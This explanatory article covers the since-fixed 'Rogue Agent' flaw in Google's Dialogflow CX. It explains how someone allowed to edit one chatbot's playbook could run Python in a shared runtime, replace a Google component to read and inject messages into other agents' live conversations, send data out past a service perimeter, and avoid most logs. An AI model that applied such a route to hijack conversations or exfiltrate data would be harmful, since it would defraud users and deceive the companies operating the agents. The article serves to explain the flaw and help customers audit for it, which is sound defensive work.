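# The "Rogue Agent" security flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX

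## What did the researchers find, and in which product?

Rogue Agent is a security flaw, since fixed, in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. The main public account is *Rogue Agent*, which the security firm Varonis published on 7 July 2026. Its researchers found that someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take over the other chatbots in the same customer project that ran custom code, read their conversations and insert messages into them. The news site Axios had the report first and covered it in *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*. On 13 July, the technology site TechRadar published Fadilpašić's *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (2026). According to its full headline, a single edit permission was enough.

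The headline is right about the permission, but the rest is misleading. The researchers altered the software that ran existing chatbots rather than creating an agent, and they did it only in Varonis's own Google Cloud environment. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the attack did not touch the language model. "Rogue" in Varonis's name for the flaw describes a chatbot under an intruder's control, not a model that starts to act on its own.

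### What Dialogflow CX is for

Google Cloud describes Dialogflow CX as a platform for adding a conversational interface to a mobile app, website, device or interactive voice response system (software that answers a company's phone line). People type or speak, and it replies in text or synthetic speech. Google also offers Dialogflow ES for smaller and simpler chatbots.

Google calls each such chatbot or voice assistant an "agent". Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics* compares it to a human agent in a call centre, except that one virtual agent handles many conversations at once. The documentation's running example is an agent that takes pizza orders. This is a more modest sense of the word than is common in writing about AI, where an agent is often a model that pursues a long task by itself.

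Many of the conversations are sensitive. Axios and Varonis both name customer support, financial services and health care as typical uses. The agents may handle personal details and payment information, and they often connect to a company's internal systems. People expect an insurer's chatbot to ask for private information, so control over its replies would be valuable to a thief. It is unclear how many companies the flaw exposed. Varonis writes that 80% of the Fortune 500 actively use AI agents, but that figure covers AI agents in general, not Dialogflow CX or the flawed feature specifically.

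Dialogflow CX is also called Conversational Agents, the name Google gave the new console, or web page, where developers build their agents. Google moved users to this console, and its notices often print both names. Dialogflow CX now has a successor, CX Agent Studio, which became generally available on 4 February 2026, according to Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio release notes*. Google Cloud calls the newer product "the evolution of Dialogflow CX" and lists the older conversational agents as legacy. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agents* warns that the new agents are "not a drop-in replacement" for Dialogflow CX playbooks, so moving across takes work. Varonis's report covers Dialogflow CX and does not mention the successor.

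### Playbooks and Code Blocks

Rogue Agent concerned playbooks, one of two ways to design a Dialogflow conversation. In a playbook, the developer writes instructions in ordinary language and a large language model carries them out. The other way is a flow, in which the developer maps out the topics and steps in advance. For example, a pizza-ordering agent would move from the order to the customer's details and then to the confirmation.

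According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, a playbook contains a name, a goal, the steps to follow, sample conversations, and parameters, which store information such as what the user has entered. An agent typically has many playbooks, each for a particular task. Every time the user says something, Dialogflow CX assembles a new prompt for the model. The prompt begins with instructions from Google that the customer can't see or edit. It then includes the available tools (connections to other services, such as one that looks up the weather), the playbook's goal and instructions word for word, as many of the sample conversations as fit, and the conversation so far. Based on this prompt, the model may answer, call a tool, or hand over to another playbook or a flow.

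Language models do not always follow written instructions, and a business may need some things to happen the same way every time. For those, the developer can add a Code Block, a piece of code in the programming language Python, to a playbook. Google Cloud's *Code blocks* describes several ways the code and the model can work together.

The simplest use is to give the model an extra ability. One of Google's examples is a short function that checks whether a number is prime. The model receives a description of the function, its input and its output, but not its code. When the playbook's instructions require the check, the model calls the function and gets back a yes or no.

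Other Code Blocks make decisions that would otherwise be left to the model. A developer can have code run when a playbook first starts, when a particular event occurs, each time before the model chooses its next action, or just before the agent carries out an action the model has chosen. The code can read the user's last input, call tools without passing the results to the model, queue actions that the agent must complete before the model is called again, and force the agent to give a fixed reply.

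Google's documentation includes a greeting that is an example of the last of these. If a welcome event occurs before ten o'clock, the agent replies "Good morning" with a picture of a coffee cup. The model neither writes this greeting nor controls whether the agent sends it. The greeting comes from a line of code, but the user has no obvious way of knowing this because it appears in the same chat window and voice as everything else.

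This is useful, and Google intended the feature to work this way. But it also gave the code access to the conversation and the ability to speak as the agent, so an attacker who gained control of the code would not need to trick the model.

Google's documentation lists limits on Code Blocks, including that they cannot contact outside servers directly and must use tools instead. However, Varonis's researchers ran code that exchanged data with an external server without using a tool, and they report that they met no restrictions on what Python they could run. The documentation page is undated, so it may not have listed the same limits when Varonis did its tests.

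The feature was fairly new when Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes* had announced it on 24 April that year, in one sentence about "better control over playbooks". Varonis does not say whether the flaw was there from the start.

### Projects and roles

Before building an agent, a developer selects or creates a project, according to Google Cloud's guide to the console. A project is a container for related resources and can hold several agents. A bank might keep an agent for lost cards and another for mortgage questions in the same project because one department pays for both or one team maintains them.

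Google Cloud uses permissions to control access to what is in a project. According to Google Cloud, the system checks whether a person or program has the required permission each time they try to do something. A permission's name usually gives the service, the kind of resource and the action. The permission that mattered here, dialogflow.playbooks.update, allows its holder to update playbooks in Dialogflow.

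An administrator can grant permissions only in bundles called roles. A role can be granted to a person, a group or a service account (an account that a program uses), and each grant applies to a particular resource or container, such as a project. A role granted on a whole project covers everything in it, because resources inherit the access rules of their container. Someone with an editing role on the bank's project could therefore change both agents. This would not be a flaw, because the administrator would have chosen to give them that access.

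Google Cloud's *Access control* explains how to narrow a role to a single agent by attaching a condition. In Google's example, a service account with such a role can reach the named agent "but not other agents in the project". If the bank hired a contractor to improve the mortgage agent and limited the contractor's role in this way, it would have good reason to think that the contractor couldn't reach the lost-card agent.

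Rogue Agent undermined that assumption. According to Varonis, an administrator could limit the edit permission to a single agent, but the limit restricted only what its holder could edit. A playbook can contain a Code Block, so anyone who could edit a playbook could also run Python code, and the code of all the agents in a project ran in one shared environment. An administrator who read only the permission's name could easily have thought it just allowed someone to change a chatbot's wording.

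### Why customers could not look inside

That shared environment belonged to Google. Customers can also add custom logic to a Dialogflow agent with a webhook, an older method in which the agent contacts a separate program during a conversation. Unlike with Code Blocks, the customer has to provide and maintain a server for this program, but can decide what else runs on the server, what it may connect to and what it records.

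With a Code Block, the developer types code into the playbook and Google runs it on Cloud Run, a service that runs packaged applications and adds capacity when demand grows. This is called a managed service, in which the provider maintains the machine and the customer uses it without being able to look inside.

Most customers would gladly accept that arrangement, because running servers securely is hard and Google has more people to do it than a typical bank or clinic. But they have to trust Google to keep each agent's code separate. Varonis writes that customers had no direct visibility into, or control over, the environment that ran their Code Blocks. They could decide who was allowed to edit a playbook, but they couldn't check whether one agent's code could interfere with another's. After Varonis found that it could, only Google could fix the problem.

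### Where the public knowledge comes from

Nearly all the technical detail comes from one report by Daniel Reyhanian, a cloud security researcher at Varonis. Varonis sells security products, and the report ends with a recommendation that organisations use two kinds of monitoring product, followed directly by an invitation to schedule a demonstration. So it makes sense to discount some of the report's language, such as its description of the flaw as "a catastrophic breach of trust".

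The flaw's existence is better established, because Google has confirmed it. A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that "the underlying issue has been fully mitigated", that the company had no known indication of customer compromise, and that customers did not need to do anything. The spokesperson also thanked researchers "like Varonis" for disclosing their findings. The published statement, which is three sentences long, does not dispute Varonis's account, but it also does not explain how the flaw worked or how far an attacker could have got.

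The number of news articles should add little confidence in the findings. SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations* retells the Varonis report and quotes it at length. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) summarizes the TechRadar article and describes the specific right to edit playbooks as "basic permissions", which makes the attack sound open to far more people than it was. None of these articles reports an independent test.

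eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) was more careful. Its staff looked for a CVE, the public identifier that organisations use to track a known flaw, and for a separate security advisory from Google. They found neither, and concluded that claims about the method and about its reach across agents should remain attributed to Varonis. Google's product documentation can fill part of the gap, since it shows what Code Blocks were for and what the access rules promised. It cannot show how Google had set up the machines behind them.

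The accounts differ slightly on how many agents an attacker could reach. Varonis writes at one point that an attacker could take control of "every agent in the same GCP project" (GCP is Google Cloud Platform). Axios says more cautiously that someone who compromised one chatbot could "in some cases" interfere with others. The Hacker News limits the danger to agents that used Code Blocks. This fits best with Varonis's own explanation, in which the shared environment ran the Code Blocks and an agent without any had no code there to hijack.

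## How could the right to edit one agent expose all the others?

Four features of Dialogflow CX together let someone with the right to edit one agent take over the others in the same project. Permission to edit a playbook included permission to run Python. The Python ran without effective restrictions. Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in a single environment, the shared runtime. Code in that runtime could change the Google software that ran everyone's Code Blocks. The route that Varonis described required all four. Changing any of the last three would have prevented the takeover, while requiring a separate permission to run code would only have reduced the number of people who could attempt it.

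### Editing a playbook included writing code

Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers who manage playbooks through their own programs, lists the Code Block as an optional field of a playbook. Anyone who could update a playbook could therefore add code or replace existing code. Varonis reports that this required no other permission and that Google had designed the feature to work this way.

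This gave an intruder a way into the runtime. Companies tend to grant the right to edit text more freely than what The Hacker News calls a code-execution right. For example, they might let a copywriter improve an agent's greeting without meaning to let the copywriter run programs.

If Google had required a separate permission for code, neither the copywriter nor a thief with the copywriter's password could have used the flaw. Developers with that permission could still have used it.

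Google does separate some other powers in this way. Its access control page lists a role for managing an agent's webhooks and includes instructions for building custom roles around the permissions for a playbook's tools. Webhooks and tools connect an agent to other systems, so it makes sense to control who can change them. A Code Block can call those same tools, but anyone who could edit a playbook could also write a Code Block for it.

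Google has not explained this choice. One likely reason is convenience, because developers have to write the instructions and the code together, which would be awkward for two people with different permissions. For instance, if a Code Block refers to another playbook or a flow, Google Cloud requires the developer to mention that playbook or flow in the instructions too.

### The documented limits did not hold

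Cloud providers routinely run their customers' code, which is normally safe because they restrict what the code can reach. Google's documentation gives the impression that Code Blocks could reach very little.

According to Google Cloud's *Code block system library*, the code can read the conversation history within the current playbook. It can also read, but not change, the session variables, which hold information that Dialogflow keeps during a conversation. The page lists three software packages that developers can import, all for exchanging structured data between programs.

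Besides the ban on contacting outside servers directly, Google Cloud states on its main Code Blocks page that a Code Block cannot contain objects that store data for later use.

Varonis researchers found that their code ran without restrictions and could look through the runtime's files, contact a server elsewhere on the internet, and leave changes that affected later conversations. A customer who read both pages would probably have imagined instead a small, closed space where short functions ran and then disappeared.

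Python makes all of this easy because it comes with modules for working with files and networks. A program can use these modules unless its environment blocks them, and a list of approved packages does not block them.

Google may have meant some of its limits as advice. "Cannot persist data" could just mean that a developer should not expect a Code Block to remember anything from one message to the next. That would help someone building an agent, but not a security team trying to work out what a hostile developer could do. The documentation does not separate what Google blocks from what it merely doesn't support, and customers had no way to inspect the runtime to find out.

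Enforcing the limits would have stopped the attack early, because a Code Block that could only read its own conversation, call its own tools and send a reply could not have reached another agent, even in a shared runtime.

### One runtime for the whole project

Google built the runtime on Cloud Run, a service with strong isolation between instances (running copies of an application). Isolation stops one program from reading or changing what belongs to another. According to Google Cloud's security overview, a virtual machine monitor, software that makes one physical computer behave like several, keeps the instances apart. An instance can hold more than one container (a package with an application and everything it needs to run), but Google warns that the boundary between containers is weaker than the one between instances.

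These boundaries protect customers from one another. Varonis and Google have reported nothing to suggest that Rogue Agent reached beyond a single project. Within a project, however, Dialogflow CX put all the agents' Code Blocks inside the same boundary, and The Hacker News reports that there was no real isolation between them.

Varonis notes that sharing a runtime "simplifies operations". A separate runtime for each agent would give Google more software to start, update and keep ready, much of it for agents that almost nobody uses.

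This choice is hard to defend because Google let administrators grant access to much less than a whole project. Besides the condition that limits someone to one agent, Google Cloud describes ready-made roles that an administrator can assign from an agent's settings page. Some of these cover a single agent, and one can be limited to a single flow inside an agent. If Google had instead told customers to treat a project as a single unit, administrators would have known that anyone who could edit one agent had to be trusted to edit them all.

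So Google restricted people's editing rights to individual agents, but restricted the code they wrote only to the project as a whole.

This explains how the condition could work correctly and still fail to protect anyone. When someone sends Dialogflow a request, the condition compares the name of the agent they want to reach with the name of the agent they are allowed to use. The contractor whom the bank hired to improve its mortgage agent would legitimately pass this check when saving a change to that agent. The contractor's code would then run in the same place as the lost-card agent's code. It could interfere there without sending Dialogflow a request to edit the lost-card agent, so the condition would not block it.

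With a separate runtime for each agent, the contractor's code could have interfered only with the mortgage agent, which the contractor already had permission to change.

### Code that could change the software running it

To take over a second agent, an intruder had to change something both agents relied on, because sharing a runtime does not by itself give one program control over another. Varonis found that an intruder could change a Google component that handled every Code Block in the project.

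The component joined the developer's code to some of Google's internal code and ran the two together. The internal code provided the documented features that a Code Block needed, including access to the conversation history and session information, and a way to send replies.

Developers did not need to change this component, but they could. The runtime's file system was writable, and the Code Blocks ran under an account with permission to modify system files. Code from one agent could therefore replace Google's component with an altered version. The altered version would then handle the other agents' Code Blocks too, with the same access to their conversations that Google's version had.

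Every Cloud Run container has a writable file system, according to Google Cloud's *container contract*, which sets out the service's general rules. This does little harm when a single company writes everything in a container, because its code can damage only its own application. But the Dialogflow runtime held Google's code beside code from several people who had permission to edit different agents, so it needed some protection between them.

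If Code Blocks had been unable to alter the component, the attack would have ended there, since Varonis describes no other way to get from one agent to the next. The agents would still have shared a runtime, and their code could still have done more than Google had documented.

The malicious code, which Varonis calls persistent, may not have lasted very long. Cloud Run keeps a container's files in memory and discards them when the instance stops. Google Cloud says an idle instance normally stays up for no more than 15 minutes, unless its owner keeps a minimum number running. Cloud Run also starts extra instances when traffic grows, and each begins from a clean copy. If the Dialogflow runtime followed these general rules, an altered component would have disappeared fairly soon in a quiet project and lasted longer in a busy one. A change in one instance would also not have appeared automatically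 in the others. Google has not published the settings it used, and Varonis does not report how long the change survived in its tests.

### An example with three bots

Suppose an insurer keeps three agents in one project, and all of them use Code Blocks. A claims bot asks customers about their accidents and injuries, and two people can edit it. A staff bot answers employees' questions about pay and leave, and five people can edit it. The third bot tells callers when the branches are open. Twelve people can edit it, because each region updates its own hours. Nobody can edit more than one bot, and the administrator has limited each person's access as Google recommends.

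On paper, two people can change the claims bot. Through the shared runtime, 19 people could have interfered with it.

| Bot | People who could edit it on paper | People who could have interfered with it through the shared runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | 19 |
| Staff | 5 | 19 |
| Opening hours | 12 | 19 |

The administrator had sensibly let only a few people edit the agent that handled medical details, and had worried less about the one that could at worst give the wrong closing time. But because the agents shared a runtime, the claims bot was only as safe as the least protected of all 19 accounts. Twelve of the 17 extra people came from the opening-hours bot, which had seemed to need the least protection.

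Suppose that each editor's account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With two accounts, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. With 19 accounts, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. The 1% is invented, and real thefts are not independent, since one convincing email can fool several people on a team. But under these assumptions, a thief would have been almost nine times as likely to be able to reach the claims bot as the administrator thought.

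Not all 19 people would have known how to use the flaw. Someone who updates opening hours, for example, may never have written any Python. But a more skilled person who stole their password could have used the flaw.

The figure of 19 also depends on all three bots having Code Blocks. If the claims bot had used none, the shared runtime would have contained no claims code to interfere with, and the figure would have stayed at two. It would also have stayed at two if the insurer had put the claims bot in its own project.

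### What an intruder could have read and sent

According to Varonis, an intruder could have read the conversation history, including the user's messages and the agent's replies, and session data, such as the identifier that Dialogflow gives each conversation. In the insurer's project, the history might have included a customer's description of an injury and the policy number that the claims bot had asked for.

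Google intended Code Blocks to read this information, but only for their own agent. The flaw let one agent's code read the same information from conversations with the other agents.

According to Google Cloud, the history available to a Code Block covers the current playbook up to the current action, which suggests a narrower view than the "full" history Varonis describes. A conversation may pass through several playbooks, and a new playbook can start with a summary of what came before, so an intruder would have read a conversation in pieces as it went along. The Hacker News refers to "live conversations", which seems right. Neither Varonis nor The Hacker News describes access to finished conversations, so a customer who had talked to the claims bot a month before the attack was probably safe.

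An intruder could also have sent messages in the agent's name. Varonis's example is a false request to log in again. If the user complied, the password would become part of the conversation the intruder was already copying, so the intruder wouldn't need a fake website to collect it.

Most advice about phishing would not have helped the user. People learn to check the sender's address and to be suspicious of links, but this request would have appeared in the company's real chat window, during a conversation the user had started. The company also could not have prevented the request by instructing the language model never to ask for passwords, because the model would not have written the message.

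Matthew Radolec, Varonis's field chief technology officer, told Axios that attackers could have tricked people into sharing passwords, insurance information or financial data, and then used these in later attacks. Varonis does not report trying the false login request on real users, so this is a prediction about how people would behave, but it is easy to believe.

### A way around the service perimeter

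Varonis reported two further weaknesses in the runtime. The Hacker News notes that an intruder could exploit either one just by running a Code Block, without altering the shared component.

The more serious one involved customers who had used Google's VPC Service Controls to set up a service perimeter, a boundary that is supposed to stop data from leaving protected cloud services. Google Cloud's *Using VPC Service Controls* states that once a customer has protected Dialogflow this way, agent data "cannot leave your service perimeter". The same applies to the requests and responses that carry a conversation.

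Under a service perimeter, Google lets a webhook connect only to certain programs inside the perimeter or to services on a private network. The page makes an exception for integrations, which let outside applications connect to an agent regardless of the perimeter, but it makes none for Code Blocks.

But Code Blocks ran in Google's environment, outside the customer's perimeter, and that environment could reach the open internet, as Cloud Run services can by default. Customers can restrict outgoing traffic from their own Cloud Run services, as Google Cloud explains in its security overview, but they could not restrict it from the Dialogflow runtime, which belonged to Google.

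Varonis researchers ran a Code Block from an agent inside a service perimeter to contact an outside server, and they report that data could travel in both directions. They say an attacker could have used the connection to send commands and gain lasting remote control of the runtime. The two-way connection makes this plausible, but the researchers do not describe sustaining such control.

On its own, this weakness would have let an intruder send out only what the code could already read, such as conversations with the agent the intruder had permission to edit. The main flaw would have extended this to conversations with other agents in the project.

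Even the limited version matters, because companies set up a perimeter partly to stop people with legitimate access to data from sending it elsewhere, and an employee with the edit permission was such a person. For CX Agent Studio, the successor to Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls for CX Agent Studio* states that tools and callbacks can't send requests to arbitrary web addresses when a perimeter is in place.

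### A credential within reach

The other weakness exposed a Google credential. A program on Cloud Run can request information about itself and a temporary access token from an internal service called the metadata server. The token proves to other Google services which service account the program is using. When Varonis's researchers queried the metadata server from a Code Block, they received tokens for a service account that Google managed.

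The metadata server is another standard part of Cloud Run, and Google Cloud says every instance exposes one. When the same company owns the program and the service account, this saves developers from having to store a password in their code. In the Dialogflow runtime, though, customers supplied the code and Google supplied the account, so a customer's code could obtain credentials that Google had meant for its own software.

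Varonis says the account had few privileges, and it does not report using the tokens to access anything else. It warns that attackers could have gained more power inside Google's own project, but only if Google had first given the account additional privileges. Neither company says this happened.

Varonis nevertheless calls the exposure "a serious architectural flaw". The Hacker News rates it as the less serious of the two weaknesses, with limited direct risk, which seems fairer. Both agree that the runtime should have blocked Code Blocks from any access to the metadata server. An engineer may later give a currently harmless account new privileges without knowing that customers' code can use it.

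### How far the tests went

The evidence is strongest for what a single Code Block could do. Varonis reports that its researchers ran unrestricted Python, replaced Google's component, contacted an outside server from behind a service perimeter and retrieved the tokens. It published the code for several of these tests and a redacted example of a token.

The evidence that an attacker could reach other agents is less direct. Varonis explains that the agents shared a runtime and that its researchers could replace the component that ran the agents' Code Blocks. It concludes that an attacker could take over the other agents. Its report does not describe a test in which code from one agent read or changed another agent's conversation, or give the number of agents in the test project.

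The conclusion is still very likely right. If the Code Blocks of two agents depend on the same component, replacing it affects both. Google, which knows how the runtime worked, has not disputed the conclusion.

Varonis also warns that using the flaw against a company with many customers could have led to large-scale phishing, breaches of regulations and damage to the company's reputation. The tests could not show how likely that was.

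Press accounts could mislead a customer trying to work out which agents were at risk. SecurityWeek repeats Varonis's phrase "every agent", and Axios does not explain what it means by "in some cases". The Hacker News first limits the danger to agents with Code Blocks, but says a few paragraphs later that it extended to every agent. eWeek writes that agents "could share" a runtime, which leaves open whether they always did.

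The published mechanism supports only the narrower claim, that an intruder could reach other agents that used Code Blocks. If a company had 30 agents in a project and three used Code Blocks, an intruder who could edit one of those three could have reached the other two, but Varonis's findings give no reason to think the remaining 27 were in danger.

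## Who could have used the flaw, and is there any sign that someone did?

Only someone who could already edit an agent in the project could have used Rogue Agent, such as an employee, a contractor, or someone who had stolen one of their logins. A customer chatting with the agent could not have used it, because a conversation gives no access to the agent's playbooks.

Varonis and Google both say they know of no real attack that used the flaw. But many customers probably had no records that would have shown one, so an attack could have gone unnoticed.

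### The roles that allow editing

Google Cloud's access control page describes four common roles that let people edit agents, along with several that don't.

| Role | What it allows in Dialogflow CX | Can an administrator limit it to one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Owner | Full access to all agents | No |
| Project Editor | Editing all agents | No |
| Dialogflow API Admin | Full access to agents | Yes |
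| Conversational Agents console Agent Editor | Editing existing agents | Yes |
| Project Viewer | Reading only | Not relevant |
| Dialogflow API Reader | Reading only | Not relevant |
| Dialogflow API Client | Holding conversations with agents | Not relevant |

The page summarises these roles without listing their individual permissions. It defines edit access as permission to create, delete, edit and read any resource, which should include updating a playbook. This is slightly uncertain for the console Agent Editor, because Google says the role can edit "most agent data" in the console. Customers can check the exact permissions in any role by opening it in the Google Cloud console, as Google Cloud explains in its overview of roles.

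The Client role is meant for programs such as a company website that passes customers' messages to an agent. Someone who stole such a program's credentials could have talked to the agent but could not have changed its code.

An agent's settings page has separate ready-made roles for flows, webhooks and test cases, but Google Cloud lists none just for playbooks. A bank using that page to let a contractor improve the mortgage agent's playbooks would have had to make the contractor a "Conversational Admin", who can also delete the agent. The bank could have created a narrower custom role, but that would still have let the contractor write Code Blocks.

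### Why broad roles widen the group

The Project Owner and Project Editor roles cover far more than chatbots. Google Cloud's *Access control for projects with IAM* (Identity and Access Management, Google's access system) describes Editor as create and update access for most resources. An engineer given this role to manage a database, who may never have opened Dialogflow, could therefore also edit every agent in the same project.

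An administrator can't fix this by adding a condition that names one agent, because Google Cloud does not allow conditions on the Owner and Editor roles. It calls them "legacy basic roles", which predate its current access system.

Suppose the insurer with three bots also keeps a customer database in the project, and six engineers have the Editor role so that they can maintain it. That role also lets them edit the claims bot. The number of people with permission to edit the bot therefore rises from two to eight, and the number who could have interfered with it through the shared runtime rises from 19 to 25.

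The engineers would have gained less from the flaw than the other editors, though, because they could already open the claims bot and add code that read its conversations. The flaw would mainly have helped them hide what they were doing.

In its security advice, Google Cloud tells customers not to grant basic roles such as Owner and Editor, which include thousands of permissions, in production (systems in real use) unless there is no alternative. But whoever creates a project becomes its owner by default, and giving a new colleague the Editor role is quicker than working out which permissions they need.

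Dialogflow's older edition, Dialogflow ES, made this especially easy. The "Developer" role in its console corresponds to Project Editor, according to Google Cloud. In *IAM Access Control*, a post on a forum for users of that edition, Zhang (2021) asked how to let a colleague work fully on an agent without giving them Editor access to the whole project. This is one person's question about a different edition, but it shows how a careful administrator could find it hard to know what to grant.

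Programs can hold editing rights too. Genesys, a call-centre software company, tells customers in *Configure Agent Assist* to give its service account both the Client and Admin roles for Dialogflow. The instructions refer to a project named for Agent Assist, so the account may not have been able to reach a company's other agents. Genesys' *What roles do I add to my Google Cloud Dialogflow service account?* says a connection to Dialogflow can also work with just the Client and Reader roles. To count everyone with the edit permission, a company would have had to include its suppliers' accounts as well as its own staff.

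Google added Code Blocks after it introduced playbooks, so anyone who could already edit a playbook would have gained the ability to run Python without any administrator deciding to allow it.

### Did the need for access make the flaw less dangerous?

The Hacker News stresses that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. This lowers the risk. When a flaw works without a login, criminals can search the internet for vulnerable systems and attack thousands of companies at once. To use Rogue Agent, they would have had to steal a suitable login at each company and find other agents worth attacking in the same project.

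A dishonest employee would have found it easier to get started but would have had more to lose. They would also have had to discover the flaw themselves, since it was not public before Google fixed it.

However, companies usually protect an account according to what they think it can do. The insurer might have required a physical security key from the engineers who run its servers, but only a password from the people who update branch opening hours. It might also have been slower to remove those people's access when they changed jobs. The accounts that looked harmless would then have been easier to steal, and the flaw made them much more useful to a thief.

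Neither Varonis nor Google says how many people typically held the edit permission. The flaw would have added very little risk at a company where two trusted developers managed every agent, since both could already read and change everything, but it could have added a lot at one that had divided its agents among many teams. Large organisations with sensitive conversations have good reasons to divide agents this way, so the need for a login should not have reassured them much.

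Widespread attacks were unlikely, but a determined thief could have attacked a particular company more easily than its administrator would have expected.

### What the two companies' statements can show

Varonis writes that it is not aware of anyone exploiting the flaw, outside of research, before Google fixed it. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise". None of the published accounts mentions a customer reporting an attack.

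Some coverage makes these statements sound stronger. Axios writes that Varonis "found no evidence" of exploitation, which could suggest that Varonis had searched for it. Varonis does not describe such a search, and it could not look inside the runtimes of Google's other customers. Its statement mainly shows that it had not been told of an attack or come across one in its other work.

Google was in a much better position to know whether anyone had used the flaw, because it ran every affected runtime. It could have looked for altered components or unexpected connections to outside servers. But Google doesn't say in its statement whether it did so, what records it had, or how far back they went. If the runtime followed Cloud Run's usual rules, an altered component would have vanished when the instance stopped. Google would then have needed records made at the time to detect an attack from the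 previous winter, because inspecting the files in June 2026 would have revealed nothing about it.

The lack of evidence is more reassuring if an attack was likely to be noticed. Suppose that, before hearing either statement, someone thought there was a 2% chance anybody had used the flaw. If Google or a customer would have noticed nine attacks out of ten, hearing that nobody noticed one should lower the estimate to about 0.2%. If they would have noticed only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 1.8%. These figures are invented, but a customer with only its own logs seems closer to the second case.

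There are better reasons, which don't depend on the logs, to think that attacks were rare or never happened. An attacker needed the right login and had to find an unpublished flaw in a fairly new feature. Anyone who already had a developer's login might also have had simpler ways to steal data. Together, these reasons make it likely that nobody used the flaw, but they can't rule out an attack on a particular customer.

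### What the logs recorded

An attack involved editing a playbook and changing Google's software inside the runtime, and customers could have seen only the playbook edit. Varonis reports that Cloud Logging, Google's service for storing and searching logs, recorded neither the software change nor the code the researchers inserted.

The edit to the playbook could leave a trace in the customer's audit logs, which record who did what, where and when. The Hacker News advises customers to check the part of these logs that covers data writes for unexpected playbook updates. However, Varonis warns that the logs do not capture exactly what changed.

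This log is off by default, which neither Varonis nor The Hacker News mentions. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, for every service except BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, customers must switch on Data Access logs, which include records of people changing data. Google says these logs can be very large and customers may have to pay for the extra storage. Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions* explains how to switch them on for Dialogflow, with separate settings for reading administrative information, reading data and writing data.

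A customer who had never switched the log on would have had no such record of past playbook updates. Switching it on after reading about Rogue Agent would have recorded only future edits.

Even customers who had switched on Data Access logging may have lost most of the useful records. An older Google Cloud price table lists a default storage period of 30 days for these logs. Binadox's *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps*, a more recent guide from a software vendor, gives the same default for their usual storage location. Customers can choose a different period, from one to 3,650 days (about ten years), according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*.

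With the default retention period, a customer who checked the log on 7 July 2026, the day Varonis published its report, could have seen updates from 7 June onwards. Google finished its repair in June, so the check would have covered a few weeks of the vulnerable period at most. The customer would have needed 439 days of records to look back to 24 April 2025, when Google announced Code Blocks. By December 2026, the log contained nothing from before the repair.

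Few customers would have had a particular reason to save older records before July, because the flaw was not yet public. Companies that keep records for a long time anyway, for example because a regulator requires it, are the most likely to have them.

Varonis writes that the missing log entries made detection "nearly impossible". The Hacker News calls an attack "hard, though not impossible" to catch from the customer's side, because the preparations left traces. The Hacker News is right about a company that had switched on the log and kept it for a year or more, but Varonis is closer to the truth for a company with Google's default settings.

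Neither judgment accounts for the people using the chatbot. If an intruder had sent them a false login request, one of them might have complained, but they would have seen no sign of an intruder who only read conversations.

### What a customer can still check

Google has repaired the flaw, but Varonis still recommends that customers review their past playbook updates. Varonis writes that Google recommends this too, although Google told Axios that customers did not need to do anything. According to Google Cloud, the ordinary role for viewing logs does not show Data Access records in their default location, so the reviewer needs the Private Logs Viewer role. Without it, a reviewer could get an empty result and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

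For a successful edit, the log records the full email address of the account that made it. It usually also records the internet address the request came from, although Google hides this for some requests from inside its own network. Varonis suggests looking for unusual internet addresses, unusual times, and accounts that rarely use Dialogflow's programming interface.

These signs are better for detecting a stolen account than someone misusing their own. If someone in another country had used a stolen password at night, the address and time would have looked odd. A dishonest contractor could have made the change from their usual workplace during normal hours. To catch that, the company would have to compare the updates with the work it had requested.

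The review also has to include agents that seem unimportant. If an intruder had used the opening-hours bot to reach the insurer's claims bot, the suspicious update would have appeared in the opening-hours bot's history, and an investigator who checked only the claims bot's history would have missed it.

Varonis also recommends searching for failed requests and reading their error messages, since malicious code may have caused some of the failures. An error by itself is weak evidence, because honest developers make mistakes too, but it is more suspicious if it appeared soon after an unexplained update. This search probably depends on the same Data Access logs, because the error message is in a part of the record that Google uses for audit logs.

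Customers without those logs can still narrow down who could have used the flaw, though not whether anyone did. The Hacker News recommends checking which roles and accounts hold the edit permission, but this shows only who holds it now. For earlier changes, a company can check its Admin Activity logs, which Google Cloud says are always on and which record changes to people's permissions. Binadox says these logs are kept for 400 days. In July 2026, a company could therefore have looked back to early June 2025 for unexpected role grants, or for accounts that should have lost their access months before.

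The remaining check is to open every agent's playbooks and confirm that someone at the company approved each Code Block. Every customer can do this, whatever logs they kept, but a clean result proves little because the visible settings could look normal after an attack. Varonis recommends this check mainly to catch "a sloppy attacker".

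## How was the flaw reported, repaired and rated?

Varonis told Google about Rogue Agent privately in November 2025 and published its findings on 7 July 2026, after Google had repaired the flaw in two stages. Google has not published a CVE or severity score for the flaw, or described what the repairs changed. It has published CVEs and scores for three other flaws in Dialogflow CX.

### From report to repair

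Google released a first security update in April 2026, about five months after the flaw was reported, and finished the repair in June, about seven months after the report. Varonis gives only the month of each step, so both intervals could be off by up to a month either way. Varonis published its findings within about five weeks of the full repair.

Google announced Code Blocks on 24 April 2025, so the flaw was open for at most about 14 months. It may have been open for less time, because no source gives the date when the shared runtime became vulnerable, and the April update may have fixed part of the flaw. If the flaw was there from the start, Google knew about it for roughly half of those 14 months.

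Customers did not know about the flaw during those months. If they had known, they could have moved their most sensitive agents into separate projects. But a public warning would also have helped attackers find the flaw. For this reason, researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly.

Google has not explained the seven-month delay, and it is hard to say whether it was too long. Google ran every affected runtime, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install anything. But changing an environment that many working chatbots depended on could have broken some of them, and Google may have needed to redesign part of that environment.

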